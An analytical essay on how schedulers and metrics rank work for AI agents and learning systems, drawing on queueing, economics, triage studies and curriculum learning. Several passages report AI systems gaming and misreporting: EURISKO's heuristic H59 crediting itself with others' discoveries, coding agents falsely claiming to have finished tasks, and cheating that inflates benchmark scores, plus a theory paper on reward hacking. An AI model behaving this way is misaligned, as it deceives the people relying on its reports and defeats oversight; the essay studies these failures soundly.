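AI agents have no money of their own, so charging for priority restrains an agent only if spending counts against the goal it was trained or instructed to pursue. A company could instead give every agent a hundred points a month to spend on priority. But if unused points expired at the end of the month, an agent with little urgent work would have no reason not to spend them on trivial tasks.

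A scheduler could also stop asking about urgency, which would leave no label to inflate. *Optimal Queue Design* (Che and Tercieux, 2023) studies a designer who controls who enters and leaves a queue, the order of service and what people know about their position. Under a mild condition, the best design admits people until the queue reaches a certain length, serves them in order of arrival and tells them only whether to join or stay. However, the paper addresses how to get people to join and stay, not how to find out whose delay does the most harm. In the example above, serving in order of arrival has a cost of 45, the same as when everybody reports "high".

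A company can also have a language model assign the labels, as SAP does. But the person who wants the work done still writes the text that the model reads, so urgent wording might raise the label. The closest evidence comes from medical triage, where models rate how soon a patient needs care. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) reports that adding short qualifiers to a patient's description changed the urgency a model assigned. For about three quarters of the characteristics tested, the positive and negative versions had significantly different effects. The qualifiers were details about patients rather than urgent phrases, so the result shows only that small additions to a text can change a label.

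The opening of a request may also have too much influence on its priority. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) describes a test in which models rated a patient's urgency at several points in a conversation with a nurse. The models settled on a rating based on the main complaint and did not properly use what came later. If models treat tickets the same way, an alarming first sentence could outweigh the reassuring details that follow it.

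Urgent wording affects how models answer questions. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025), nearly all the models tested wrote shorter answers when the prompt expressed urgency. Their accuracy hardly changed on two easier sets of questions, and five of the six models did better on a hard set. These results are about how a model does a task, not when a scheduler would start it.

Designers can check their own scheduler by giving its model the same facts in different tones. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) created such variants for triage by rewriting patients' messages to sound emphatic or uncertain. If the priority label changes with the tone, people will probably learn which tone raises their priority.

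### The system that scores its own work

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Douglas Lenat of Stanford University developed EURISKO, a program meant to discover new concepts and heuristics (rules of thumb) in fields such as mathematics and circuit design. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes how the program chose its own work and how one of its heuristics got an almost perfect score without contributing anything.

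EURISKO kept a separate list of tasks, called an agenda, for each broad topic. It chose a topic and stayed on it for minutes or occasionally days, because a program that switched topics as soon as progress slowed would make only superficial discoveries. Within the topic, it chose a task, such as finding examples of prime numbers that read the same backwards, and then looked for heuristics that might help.

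Each task in EURISKO had a rating based on the reasons for doing it. Before starting the top task, the program checked those reasons again and updated the rating. If the task now rated below the second one, it went back into the list and the program checked the new top task. Suppose the three highest ratings are 900, 850 and 800. If the first falls to 700 when checked and the second to 840, EURISKO runs the second.

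The program doesn't need to check the third task, provided that ratings only fall. Lenat found that this was nearly always true, since reasons often went out of date while a task waited but new ones rarely appeared. The method saves a lot of checking, but it corrects only overestimates. If a task rated 300 has since become worth 950, re-rating the tasks at the top won't correct its rating.

EURISKO made some corrections after finishing a task. If the task had failed, the program usually put it back on the agenda, along with new tasks that might make it possible. If one of those succeeded, the original task's priority was supposed to rise.

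EURISKO also rated the worth of its concepts and heuristics on a scale from 0 to 1000. For some concepts it kept two ratings, one for how useful the thing was in its field and one for how useful the concept had been to the program. In a war game about designing fleets of spaceships, energy guns started at 500 on both. Their rating as weapons fell to 100 after many simulated battles, because enough armour made a ship immune to them. Their rating as a concept fell only to 400, after EURISKO spent time comparing them with other weapons and learned little.

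EURISKO stored heuristics in the same way as other concepts, so it could create, change and rate them too. When several heuristics applied to a task, the program preferred those with higher worth, other things being equal.

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues examined the rule but couldn't see what made it so good. They then monitored it as it ran. Whenever the program made a new conjecture with a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so it got credit for discoveries made by others.

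H59 is a case of metric manipulation because it changed only the record behind the score. This required no intention to deceive, since EURISKO varied its rules and favoured those with high scores. H59's high score led people to examine it closely. A rule that gave itself less credit and scored 700 might have escaped notice.

Deleting H59 wouldn't have solved the problem, because another rule could do something similar. Adding a check wouldn't have been enough either, because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code and could change any safeguard Lenat put there. A rule that disabled the check would keep its undeserved credit. Lenat eventually set aside a small amount of protected code that the rest of the system couldn't modify.

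This went against an original aim of the design, which was to let the program improve its own control code. The loss may have been small, since Lenat reports that EURISKO's attempts to do so had always produced bugs.

Lenat's own account of H59 is one paragraph long. He doesn't print the rule, say how long it went unnoticed or list what the protected code contained. He also played a large part in the program's results. During the work on the war game, he reviewed its output after every twelve hours or so of running, removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. The case is good evidence that a program can raise its own score in this way, but it doesn't show how often this happens or how well the remedy works.

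Protected code can stop a rule from editing the record, but it can't make the score a better measure of worth. EURISKO could not change the rules of the war game, yet it won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982 mainly by finding loopholes in them. Under one rule, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat was satisfied because his goal was to win the tournament. If he had wanted to learn about real naval design, the victories would have been misleading.

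*OrcaLoca* (2025) describes a more recent system whose own output can raise a priority score. The system is an agent that searches code for the source of a reported fault, using a language model to propose where to look. Each proposed action normally starts with a priority of 1. If the model proposes the same action again, its priority becomes the number of times the model has proposed it, because repetition is taken to show where the model's attention is. The system also has a mechanism for removing redundant actions. But a model may repeat a suggestion because it is stuck. Preventing edits to the counter wouldn't help, since the counter would be recording the repetitions correctly.

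## Does finishing more tasks mean doing more useful work?

The number of tasks finished is probably the most common measure of how well a queue is working, since the system records it anyway. It is also easy to raise, because whoever picks the next task can choose a short one, and whoever does the task can skip the parts nobody checks.

A scheduler has to run the shortest task first to keep the count of finished tasks as high as possible at every moment. In the earlier three-task example, that rule raised the total delay cost by 27 percent. The count also doesn't measure how well the work was done, a problem for which economists have a standard model.

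### What happens to work that nobody counts

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of workers with several duties, only some of which are easy to measure. In their model, rewarding workers for the easily measured duties draws effort away from the others.

Suppose a programmer spends *x* hours a day fixing faults, which the company counts, and *y* hours checking the fixes, which it doesn't. She cares about both, so an hour of either is worth 6 to her. The company adds a bonus of *r* for each hour of fixing. The effort costs her ½*x*² + ½*y*² + ½*xy*, where the last term means that time spent on one duty makes the other more tiring. She adds hours of each until the next hour would cost her as much as it brings:

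- fixing: 6 + *r* = *x* + ½*y*
- checking: 6 = *y* + ½*x*

The solution is *x* = 4 + 4*r*/3 and *y* = 4 − 2*r*/3. Each point of bonus adds 80 minutes of fixing and removes 40 minutes of checking. She checks less because she finds checking more tiring after more hours of fixing, not because the bonus has made it less valuable to her.

Whether this hurts the company depends on how the two duties combine. If a day's work were worth *x* + *y*, each point of bonus would add more value than it removed. But suppose an unchecked fix is useless, so the day's work is worth *x* × *y*.

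| Bonus per hour of fixing | Hours of fixing | Hours of checking | Worth of the day's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 4.5 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus helps because she works longer in total. With the largest bonus, she does three times as much counted work as without one, but all of it is worthless.

The best bonus also depends on how strongly the duties compete for her energy. If the last term of her cost is *kxy* instead of ½*xy*, the best bonus is 3(1 − *k*)²/*k*. This is 1.5 when *k* is 0.5 but only 0.15 when *k* is 0.8, where a bonus of 1.5 would end all checking. When *k* is 1, only her total hours tire her, so any bonus moves her whole day to fixing and the best bonus is zero. These figures ignore what the bonus costs the company, which would be a reason to make it smaller.

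Weak incentives are better when the uncounted work is essential and competes closely with the counted work. Many AI agents face this kind of competition because they have a fixed allowance of tokens, and tokens used to write a fix can't also be used to check it.

### What the model proves about AI agents

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies Holmström and Milgrom's model to AI. In this version, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its output, such as accuracy and clarity. The designer cares about all of them but scores only some. More effort on a quality always improves it, but with diminishing returns.

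The agent gives each scored quality a weight of *λ* × its reward + (1 − *λ*) × its true worth. Here *λ*, between 0 and 1, measures how much scoring, rather than the designer's real goal, drives the agent's behaviour. An unscored quality earns no reward, so its weight is (1 − *λ*) × its true worth.

Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into an unscored quality than the designer would want, and that the total value of the work is always lower than it could be. Unscored qualities have the lowest weights relative to their true worth, so if one of them received more than its ideal effort, every other quality would too, and the total effort would exceed the budget.

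The theorem doesn't give the size of the loss. Suppose the work has two equally important qualities, only one of which is scored. Each equals the square root of the effort put into it, and the reward for the scored quality equals its true worth. When *λ* is 0.5, the agent spends 80 percent of its effort on the scored quality, and the work loses about 5 percent of its value. When *λ* is 0.9, the agent spends 99 percent of its effort on the scored quality, and the loss is about 23 percent.

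Wang and Huang call their axioms undeniable, but their model has a fixed budget, which rules out the longer hours that made the programmer's small bonus beneficial. In their model, scoring only part of the work can therefore never help. A fixed budget is a fair assumption for an agent with a token limit, but a less natural one for training, where a model may learn to do a job at all because of the rewards.

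One of their corollaries is also too strong. They state that the agent puts too much effort into any scored quality whose reward exceeds its true worth. Suppose three qualities are each worth 1, *λ* is 0.5, and the two scored ones earn rewards of 2 and 9. Under the same square-root rule, the first gets only about 8 percent of the effort instead of the ideal third, because the second takes nearly all of it.

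A second theorem by Wang and Huang concerns agents with many tools. It assumes that each tool adds one quality to check and that a fixed share of tool pairs each add another, such as whether the agent correctly passes one tool's output to the other. If every pair counts, ten tools give 55 qualities and a hundred tools give 5,050. Five checks per tool would cover 91 percent of the qualities with ten tools and 10 percent with a hundred. As the number of tools grows, the covered share approaches zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs.

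That much follows from the assumptions. Wang and Huang also conclude that the harm grows without limit, but they rely on the first theorem, which doesn't compare systems with different coverage. Most of the 5,050 qualities might hardly matter, or a few good checks might catch most of the damage. They report no experiments, but they suggest giving the same model more tools and measuring whether the unscored qualities get worse.

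### Doctors who choose their next patient

*Task Selection and Workload* (KC, Staats and colleagues, 2020) examines what people do when they can choose which task to complete, using six years of records from an emergency department. Doctors there pick their patients from a shared queue after a nurse has assessed how serious each case is. A 2017 working paper by KC and colleagues covers two years and more than 90,000 visits, and gives detailed estimates.

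In the working paper, each extra patient already in a doctor's care raised the odds of choosing a less serious case next by 18 percent. At that rate, a doctor with seven patients has about 2.3 times the odds of making that choice as a doctor with two. Some of this may be sensible, since a serious case could be better off with the colleague who has only two patients, but it still meant that the busiest doctors leaned towards the patients who could wait most safely.

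When a doctor had four patients, which is close to the average, the estimates imply that less serious patients stayed about half as long as serious ones. In the published study, KC and colleagues found that choosing easier patients initially seemed to increase the number treated per shift, but after they adjusted for the complexity of the cases, it was associated with lower output. In an invented example, a doctor who treats twelve patients needing 3 units of work each does less work (36 units) than one who treats nine patients needing 5 units each (45 units).

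The working paper also split the doctors in half by how strongly they favoured easy cases under pressure. The half with the stronger preference took 5.6 percent longer per patient after accounting for difficulty, and generated 0.29 fewer billing units per patient, compared with an average of 5.15. KC and colleagues describe this as a long-run disadvantage and suggest that doctors who avoid hard cases learn less from their work. In the published data, doing easy tasks rather than hard ones was associated with smaller gains in speed with experience.

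The evidence for the short-run effect is stronger. The 5.6 percent is a difference between two groups of doctors, not a change in the same doctors over time, and some doctors may avoid hard cases because they were already slow with them.

KC and colleagues also ran a laboratory experiment, described in the working paper, with 232 people. All of them copied a text, and half also had to count certain words in a song as they typed. When they were offered an easy or a difficult word puzzle, 14 percent of the busier group and 39 percent of the others chose the difficult one. People were assigned to the groups at random, so the extra load probably caused the difference. The reason is less clear. In the 2017 version, KC and colleagues attribute it to the good feeling of finishing something and find no support for a sense of progress as the cause, while in the published version they attribute it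 to fatigue and a sense of progress.

### Radiologists who reorder their queues

Emergency doctors at least gained speed in the short run, but *Discretionary Task Ordering* (Ibanez, Clark and colleagues, 2018) found that radiologists slowed down when they chose their own order. Each radiologist had a personal queue of scans in a set order but could read them in a different one. Across 2.4 million diagnoses, the radiologists tended to bring forward scans they expected to finish quickly and to group similar scans together.

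The hospitals' system assigned scans to queues at random, so chance affected how much opportunity each doctor had to reorder them. Ibanez and colleagues used this variation to estimate the effect of reordering itself, because doctors who reorder a lot may differ in other ways from those who don't. Reordering lowered productivity, and picking the shortest scans first was especially harmful. The loss was smaller for doctors with more experience, although they also reordered more.

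Reading similar scans in a row helped when they happened to arrive together, but did harm when doctors grouped the scans themselves. Doctors can't read scans while they search the queue for similar ones, and Ibanez and colleagues conclude that choosing takes more time than the repetition saves.

The time spent choosing tasks hardly matters for a scheduler that sorts a list of numbers in a few milliseconds. It may matter for an orchestrator that has a language model reread the whole backlog before every choice, because the reading uses time and tokens that could have gone into the work.

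### Code that passes the tests

AI agents that write software have a more exact definition of a finished task, because automatic tests can check the result. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, compared such tests with the judgement of maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software.

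METR had four maintainers of three projects review 296 changes written by five AI models, without telling them who or what had written each one. Most of these changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and this time they accepted only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model whose changes were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100 percent.

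Even after this correction, the models' average success rate was 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the tests. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. METR's uncorrected figures imply that they accepted about 37 percent of the AI changes that passed.

Some of the rejected changes worked but were badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the program or didn't fix the fault at all. A scheduler that relies on the tests would close all of these tickets, including those where the customer still had the original problem.

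The two measures can also improve at different rates. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the number of changes passing the tests rose from 51 to 60 out of 95, but the share that the maintainers accepted hardly moved. Most of the improvement was in work that now failed only on code quality. But METR considers the evidence for a widening gap weak. Across all five models, the maintainers' measure improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than the tests, with a standard error of 5.5. Among only the models that were the best of their time, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

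METR doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write acceptable code. Each had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer usually revises a change after a maintainer comments on it. The tasks were also small, and human solutions averaged about 17 lines. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

Tests can also be too strict. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, a project's tests often check for one specific change, so they may reject another solution that works just as well. METR checked for this by showing the maintainers 31 changes that had failed the tests, and found a valid change for only 1 of the 27 faults covered. In that sample, at least, tests accepted invalid changes much more often than they rejected valid ones.

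Results for newer models suggest that better test scores don't have to come with worse code. SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which agents keep building on their own earlier code, also scores the code for verbosity and erosion. Claude Opus 4.6 passed the core tests at 53.8 percent of checkpoints, compared with 35.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its code was more verbose (0.965 against 0.909) but less eroded (0.442 against 0.485).

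Acceptance by a maintainer is a better proxy of useful work than a passed test, but a maintainer can still accept a tidy repair to a feature that nobody uses.

### When the agent reports its own completion

Much of the work in a backlog has no automatic test, so the system may have only the agent's claim that a task is finished. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) repeats a story from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. A user asked Claude Code to go through 80 files and fix what it could. The agent said it had done all 80 and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11. The story is second-hand, but OpenAI has acknowledged that its coding agent Codex sometimes falsely claimed to have finished extremely difficult or impossible tasks, including a request to modify code that didn't exist.

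Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* draws mainly on one researcher's use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks with vague instructions, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and then reported that it had finished. It tended to skip the harder parts, especially where an omission wouldn't be obvious. Opus 4.6 did this less. When the researcher asked whether it had followed all the instructions, the model typically replied at once that it hadn't.

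The researcher also had other copies of the model review the work, which helped but didn't solve the problem. Reviewers sometimes concluded from the written summary that an agent had achieved something it hadn't. Their ratings could be a poor guide to progress, partly because attempts that involved cheating got less done but looked better. A scheduler that rewarded agents for good reviews would then favour some of the worst work.

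The researcher says it was unusual to use the models on very difficult tasks with little supervision, and that doing so probably made the problem more common. Both models have since been replaced. The essay gives a 70 percent chance that the behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year on comparable work, but predicts that it will persist on tasks that are very hard to check.

These reports show that completion is sometimes overstated, but not how often. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives data from 1,750 attempts by four models at 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every trial, but an independent check found that it had solved the task in only 44 percent of trials. Submitting work isn't necessarily a claim that it is correct, but a system that counted each submission as a finished task would have reported more than twice the true number.

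Cheating can distort the count even more. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, and over 270 hours if it counted them as completed tasks. The higher estimate is beyond the range where METR trusts its test.

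Training may be one cause of overstatement. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that the people who grade models' answers tend to prefer longer ones because they look more thorough. Longer answers cost more, so developers then train the models to be brief, and if they overdo it, the models do less than the user asked. In Wang and Huang's terms, the grader scores how thorough an answer looks but not the work it leaves out. The Redwood researcher also suspects poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during training.

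A false report of completion is worse for a queue than a low priority score, because it removes the task from the backlog. A neglected task stays there, and ageing can eventually raise its priority. In Russell's story, the other 69 files would never have come up again if the user hadn't looked.

False claims of completion can also lead an orchestrator to assign more of the kind of work that produces them. Suppose it favours whichever type of task has the highest completion rate. Its agents attempt ten programming tasks, and the tests correctly accept six. They also attempt ten market research reports and claim to have finished all ten, although only four are any good. The recorded completion rates are 60 percent for programming and 100 percent for reports, so the orchestrator assigns more reports, even though the agents produce more useful work when they program.

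### When a count is good enough

Completion counts are useful because they take almost no effort to collect and are available the same day, whereas a company may need months to find out whether a new feature was worth building. A system has to finish something to be useful, so a sudden fall in the count is usually a sign of trouble. Even SAP's scheduler, which ranks mainly by labels, gives a small bonus for completed steps.

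Differences in worth also tend to average out over a large number of tasks. Suppose the standard deviation of a task's worth equals its mean, and two agents finish 130 and 100 tasks that neither of them chose. The expected difference in total worth is 30 times the mean, and its standard deviation is √(130 + 100), or about 15, times the mean. The probability that the first agent has done more useful work is then about 98 percent. If a few tasks are worth far more than the rest, so that the standard deviation of a task's worth is five times the mean, the probability falls to roughly 65 percent.

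The calculation fails if the agents pick their own tasks. The first agent's lead disappears if its tasks are worth 23 percent less on average than the second agent's, which could easily happen if it prefers short tasks. The doctors KC and colleagues studied turned to easier patients as they got busier, so a count of finished tasks may be least reliable when the queue is longest, which is also when the choice of tasks matters most.

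The count also needs a check that covers most of what makes the work valuable. If an agent converts a thousand files to a new format, a program can compare the contents of each one with the original, so few defects would stay hidden. Some unmeasured qualities improve along with the measured ones. Wang and Huang note that careful reasoning can improve accuracy and coherence together, so scoring one would partly protect the other. But counting fixes doesn't protect checking in the same way, because checking a fix takes time that the agent could spend on the next one.

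Goodhart's law suggests that the number of finished tasks is safer for a manager to glance at each week than to base decisions on. If an orchestrator uses that number to decide which agents get more work, agents that finish quickly and check little will gradually do a larger share of the work, even if no agent changes its behaviour.

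## How do learning systems choose what to practise on, and where do their rules mislead?

A system that is still learning gains little from finishing tasks it could already do. When a developer trains a model, the queue holds practice material, such as labelled pictures, game levels or mathematics problems, and there is usually more of it than the budget covers. The goal is for the model to do well later on tasks it hasn't seen. A practice item's value is how much it contributes to that goal, but measuring this directly means training on the item and testing the model again, which takes far more computation than the training alone. Developers therefore rank items by something easier to measure, usually how well the model does on them now.

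### Prediction error and the noisy television

One old idea is to send a learner wherever its predictions are worst, because it seems to have most to learn there. Burda, Edwards and colleagues tried this in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), using 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. Each agent learned to predict what it would observe after its next action. Its only reward was the size of its error, and it never received the game's score.

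In the better of two versions, the agents collected more points than a randomly acting agent in 75 percent of the Atari games. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers tend to put new things along the route to success, so a player who looks for novelty also makes progress. The agents also learned to avoid dying, because it sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

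But some things are unpredictable because they are random, and no amount of practice will change that. Burda and colleagues didn't see this problem in the games, so they tested for it in a maze of nine rooms with a reward only in the last. Agents that learned from this reward alone never found it, while agents also rewarded for prediction errors usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and gave the agents an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents reached the goal consistently after a long time.

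Prediction error includes both what the agent hasn't learned yet and noise that no agent could learn to predict. Practice reduces only the first part, so noise makes up a growing share of the error. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a grid in which half of the cells show 200 new random binary values on every visit. The best guess for each value is one half, and it is always wrong by one half, so the total error stays at √(200 × 0.25), or about 7.07, however long the agent practises.

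According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the first remedy was proposed in 1991 and rewards a fall in the error instead of the error itself, so random cells and mastered cells both score about zero. Another remedy is to predict only the parts of the scene that the agent can affect. That excludes a television that changes channels by itself, but not one with a remote control, like the one in the maze. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a measure that is unaffected by a television flipping between a few preset images but could trap an agent forever in front of an endless series of new ones, which the agent may learn without getting any better at the maze.

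### High loss and the mislabelled picture

When a model learns from labelled examples, the counterpart of prediction error is the *loss*, which is high when the model gives an example's label a low probability. Training on the examples with the highest loss avoids wasting time on those the model already knows, but it also favours mislabelled examples, such as a picture of a coat labelled "sock".

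Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, proposed subtracting the part of the loss that training can't remove. They set some data aside, called the holdout set, and train a small model on it. The score of an example with input *x* and label *y* is then

score = *L*(*y* | *x*; training data so far) − *L*(*y* | *x*; holdout data)

The first term is the main model's loss. The second is the small model's loss, which they call the irreducible loss. The table shows the effect with invented figures.

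| Picture | Main model's loss | Irreducible loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Mislabelled | 4.0 | 4.2 | −0.2 |
| Correct but very unusual | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary, not yet learned | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

Ranking by loss would put the mislabelled picture first, while the new score puts the ordinary one first.

The formula comes from asking which example would most improve the model's predictions on the holdout set. By Bayes' rule, learning one example improves the prediction of the holdout labels by exactly as much as learning the holdout labels would improve the prediction of that example. The second improvement is much easier to estimate, because the small model needs training only once. But the practical version makes several approximations, and on an easy set of handwritten digits its ranking had a correlation of only 0.51 with that of the most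 faithful version Mindermann and colleagues could compute.

It still worked well in their tests, which included two image sets where they gave 10 percent of the images random labels. The table shows final accuracy.

| Picture set | Highest loss first | Random order | Loss minus irreducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 with random labels added | 28% | 85% | 91% |
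| CIFAR-100 | 42% | 54% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100 with random labels added | 4% | 50% | 60% |
| Clothing-1M (pictures from the web) | 65% | 70% | 72% |

On Clothing-1M, the method needed on average 18 times fewer training steps than training in random order to reach the same accuracy. It saved much less computation, a factor of 2.7 in the one case reported, because it has to score ten candidates for every example it trains on.

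The time spent on scoring mattered when others tried the method on language. In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) gave each method the same computing time to train BERT, an early language model. After six hours, the model averaged 75.7 on a standard set of language tests with the irreducible-loss method and 77.1 with random order. After 24 hours, the averages were 77.8 and 78.3. The method had no advantage even when they ignored scoring time. The two studies don't contradict each other, since Mindermann and colleagues counted passes through the data, and their method's advantage over random order grew when they added wrong labels.

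The holdout set also determines what the method treats as worth learning. If a group rarely appears in it, examples of that group will have a high irreducible loss and a low score. Mindermann and colleagues warn that the method may neglect minority groups for this reason, though they add that it could also favour them, because a model learns the majority sooner. The method can also favour label errors that follow a pattern. If every wolf in both sets is labelled "husky", the small model learns the mistake, the irreducible loss is low, and the main model practises it.

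### Scores that were meant to estimate regret

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, and it often practises on computer-generated levels. A popular approach picks the levels with the highest *regret*, which is the gap between the best possible player's result on a level and the agent's. Regret is zero on impossible levels, because even the best player fails, and on mastered levels, because the agent already does as well as the best player.

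Calculating regret requires knowing how the best player would do, which is rarely possible, so researchers use estimates. One estimate, MaxMC, takes the agent's best result so far on a level and subtracts the result the agent expects. Suppose success counts as 1 and failure as 0. If the agent always solves a level but expects only 0.7, the estimate is 0.3, although the true regret is 0. If it has never solved another solvable level and expects 0.1, the estimate is −0.1, although the true regret is 1. The estimate therefore ranks the mastered level above the one the agent still has to learn.

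Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested two such estimates on 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, chosen so that the agent's success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1. They compared the estimates with learnability, which they define as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate. In this product, *p* is the chance of a success to learn from and 1 − *p* is the room for improvement. Learnability peaks at 0.25 when *p* is one half. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with the success rate. The other estimate, positive value loss, correlated weakly with learnability but was so noisy that mastered levels ranked alongside useful ones. Rutherford and colleagues think the likely cause is that the agent predicts its own results badly when it can see little of its surroundings.

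They also looked at the levels that each method had kept for practice, averaged over training.

| How the levels were chosen | Mean success rate | Mean *p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised level replay with MaxMC | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| Prioritised level replay with positive value loss | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| ACCEL, which also alters levels, with MaxMC | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| ACCEL with positive value loss | 0.94 | 0.01 |
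| Random sample | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Highest *p*(1 − *p*) | 0.59 | 0.22 |

The regret-based methods mostly gave their agents levels they could already solve, and these offered hardly more to learn than a random sample. The designers had assumed that the regret estimates were accurate, and the overall results had been good enough not to raise suspicion.

Rutherford and colleagues then used *p*(1 − *p*) itself as the score. In the robot task, their system tried the agent on 5,000 random levels after every fifty updates and kept the hundred with the highest scores. Agents from all methods did about equally well on average over solvable levels, but the new agents did better on the levels that each method's own agents found hardest. A full run took about 46 minutes, compared with 42 for prioritised level replay.

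The results supported the theory behind regret. When the researchers used only solvable levels and scored them by 1 − *p*, which is then close to true regret, the agents did as well as with *p*(1 − *p*). When the pool included unsolvable levels, the same score did badly, because those levels have a *p* of 0 and get the top score. Giving equal priority to every level the agent sometimes solved did worse than *p*(1 − *p*) but still beat the regret estimates, so part of the gain comes from leaving out levels the agent always or never solves. The *p*(1 − *p*) score applies only to tasks that the agent either passes or fails.

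### Pass rates in the training of language models

Developers now train language models in a similar way on tasks a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. The model attempts each problem several times, and a checker accepts or rejects each attempt. Here *p* is the pass rate, the share of attempts the checker accepts. The developer must choose which problems the model attempts before Heddle's scheduler decides when each attempt runs.

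In a common method called GRPO, the training program compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

The program makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely in future and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If the checker accepts two of eight attempts, the mean reward is 0.25, so the two accepted attempts have positive advantages and the other six have negative ones. If it accepts all eight or none, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the eight attempts.

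If each attempt passes with probability *p*, the chance that all *G* attempts in a group pass or all fail, and so give no signal, is *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. *ThinkPrior* (2026) calculates this for eight attempts. At a pass rate of 0.5, 99.2 percent of groups give a signal, but at 0.05 or 0.95 only 33.7 percent do.

*Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) proves, under some assumptions, that the improvement from one small training step on a problem with pass rate *p* is at most a certain factor times *p*(1 − *p*). This rules out much improvement from problems where *p*(1 − *p*) is low, but doesn't guarantee any where it is high. The limit also doesn't apply to the usual form of GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the dependence on *p*. The pass rate then matters only because it affects how often all the attempts in a group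 get the same result and so give no signal. This makes the exact target pass rate less important. A problem with a pass rate of 0.2 has 64 percent of the maximum *p*(1 − *p*), but it gives a signal 84 percent as often as a problem at 0.5.

One system samples four times as many problems as it needs, tries each one eight times and trains on the quarter with the highest scores. In five comparisons using small models, this raised final accuracy by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points. On MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 19.1 to 21.8 percent with one training method, and the model matched the ordinary run's best result in 2.5 times fewer steps. Each step took 280 seconds instead of 220, so the model reached that result in about half the time.

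As a model improves, a fixed set of problems has fewer left that it sometimes fails. *Frontier Learning* (Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2026) therefore generates new problems during training. It scores a problem 0 if no attempt passes, and otherwise 1 minus the share of attempts that pass. With eight attempts, one pass gives 0.875 and seven give 0.125, whereas *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the pass rate, is the same for both. On average, the score is highest at a pass rate of about 0.26. An ageing term also raises the priority of a difficulty level by a fixed amount for every step since the system last used it. In the most striking result, on a puzzle task called DICE, the model reached 71.8, compared with 33.3 for the baselines, which had stopped improving. The comparison combines better selection with a fresh supply of problems, so it doesn't show how much the score contributed.

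*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) tested whether models learn deductive reasoning better when they start with easy problems. It found no consistent advantage over random order with the same training budget, across several datasets, model families and training methods. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) had reported gains from an easy-to-hard order, especially on hard tasks. In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026), moving to moderately harder problems sometimes helped, but increasing the difficulty further didn't reliably do so. The null result doesn't directly test selection by *p*(1 − *p*), because a system can choose problems with a current pass rate of one half without following a fixed order. But it is a reason not to assume that a sensible-looking way of choosing problems beats random choice.

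### How well does anyone know the pass rate?

A pass rate measured on a few attempts is a noisy estimate. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that, in its setting, difficulty labels based on 8 to 16 attempts per problem had an agreement of only 0.63 to 0.73 on repeated measurement, and it estimates that an agreement of 0.90 would take 242 attempts. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, it has a 92 percent chance of failing all first eight, in which case the problem looks the same as an impossible one.

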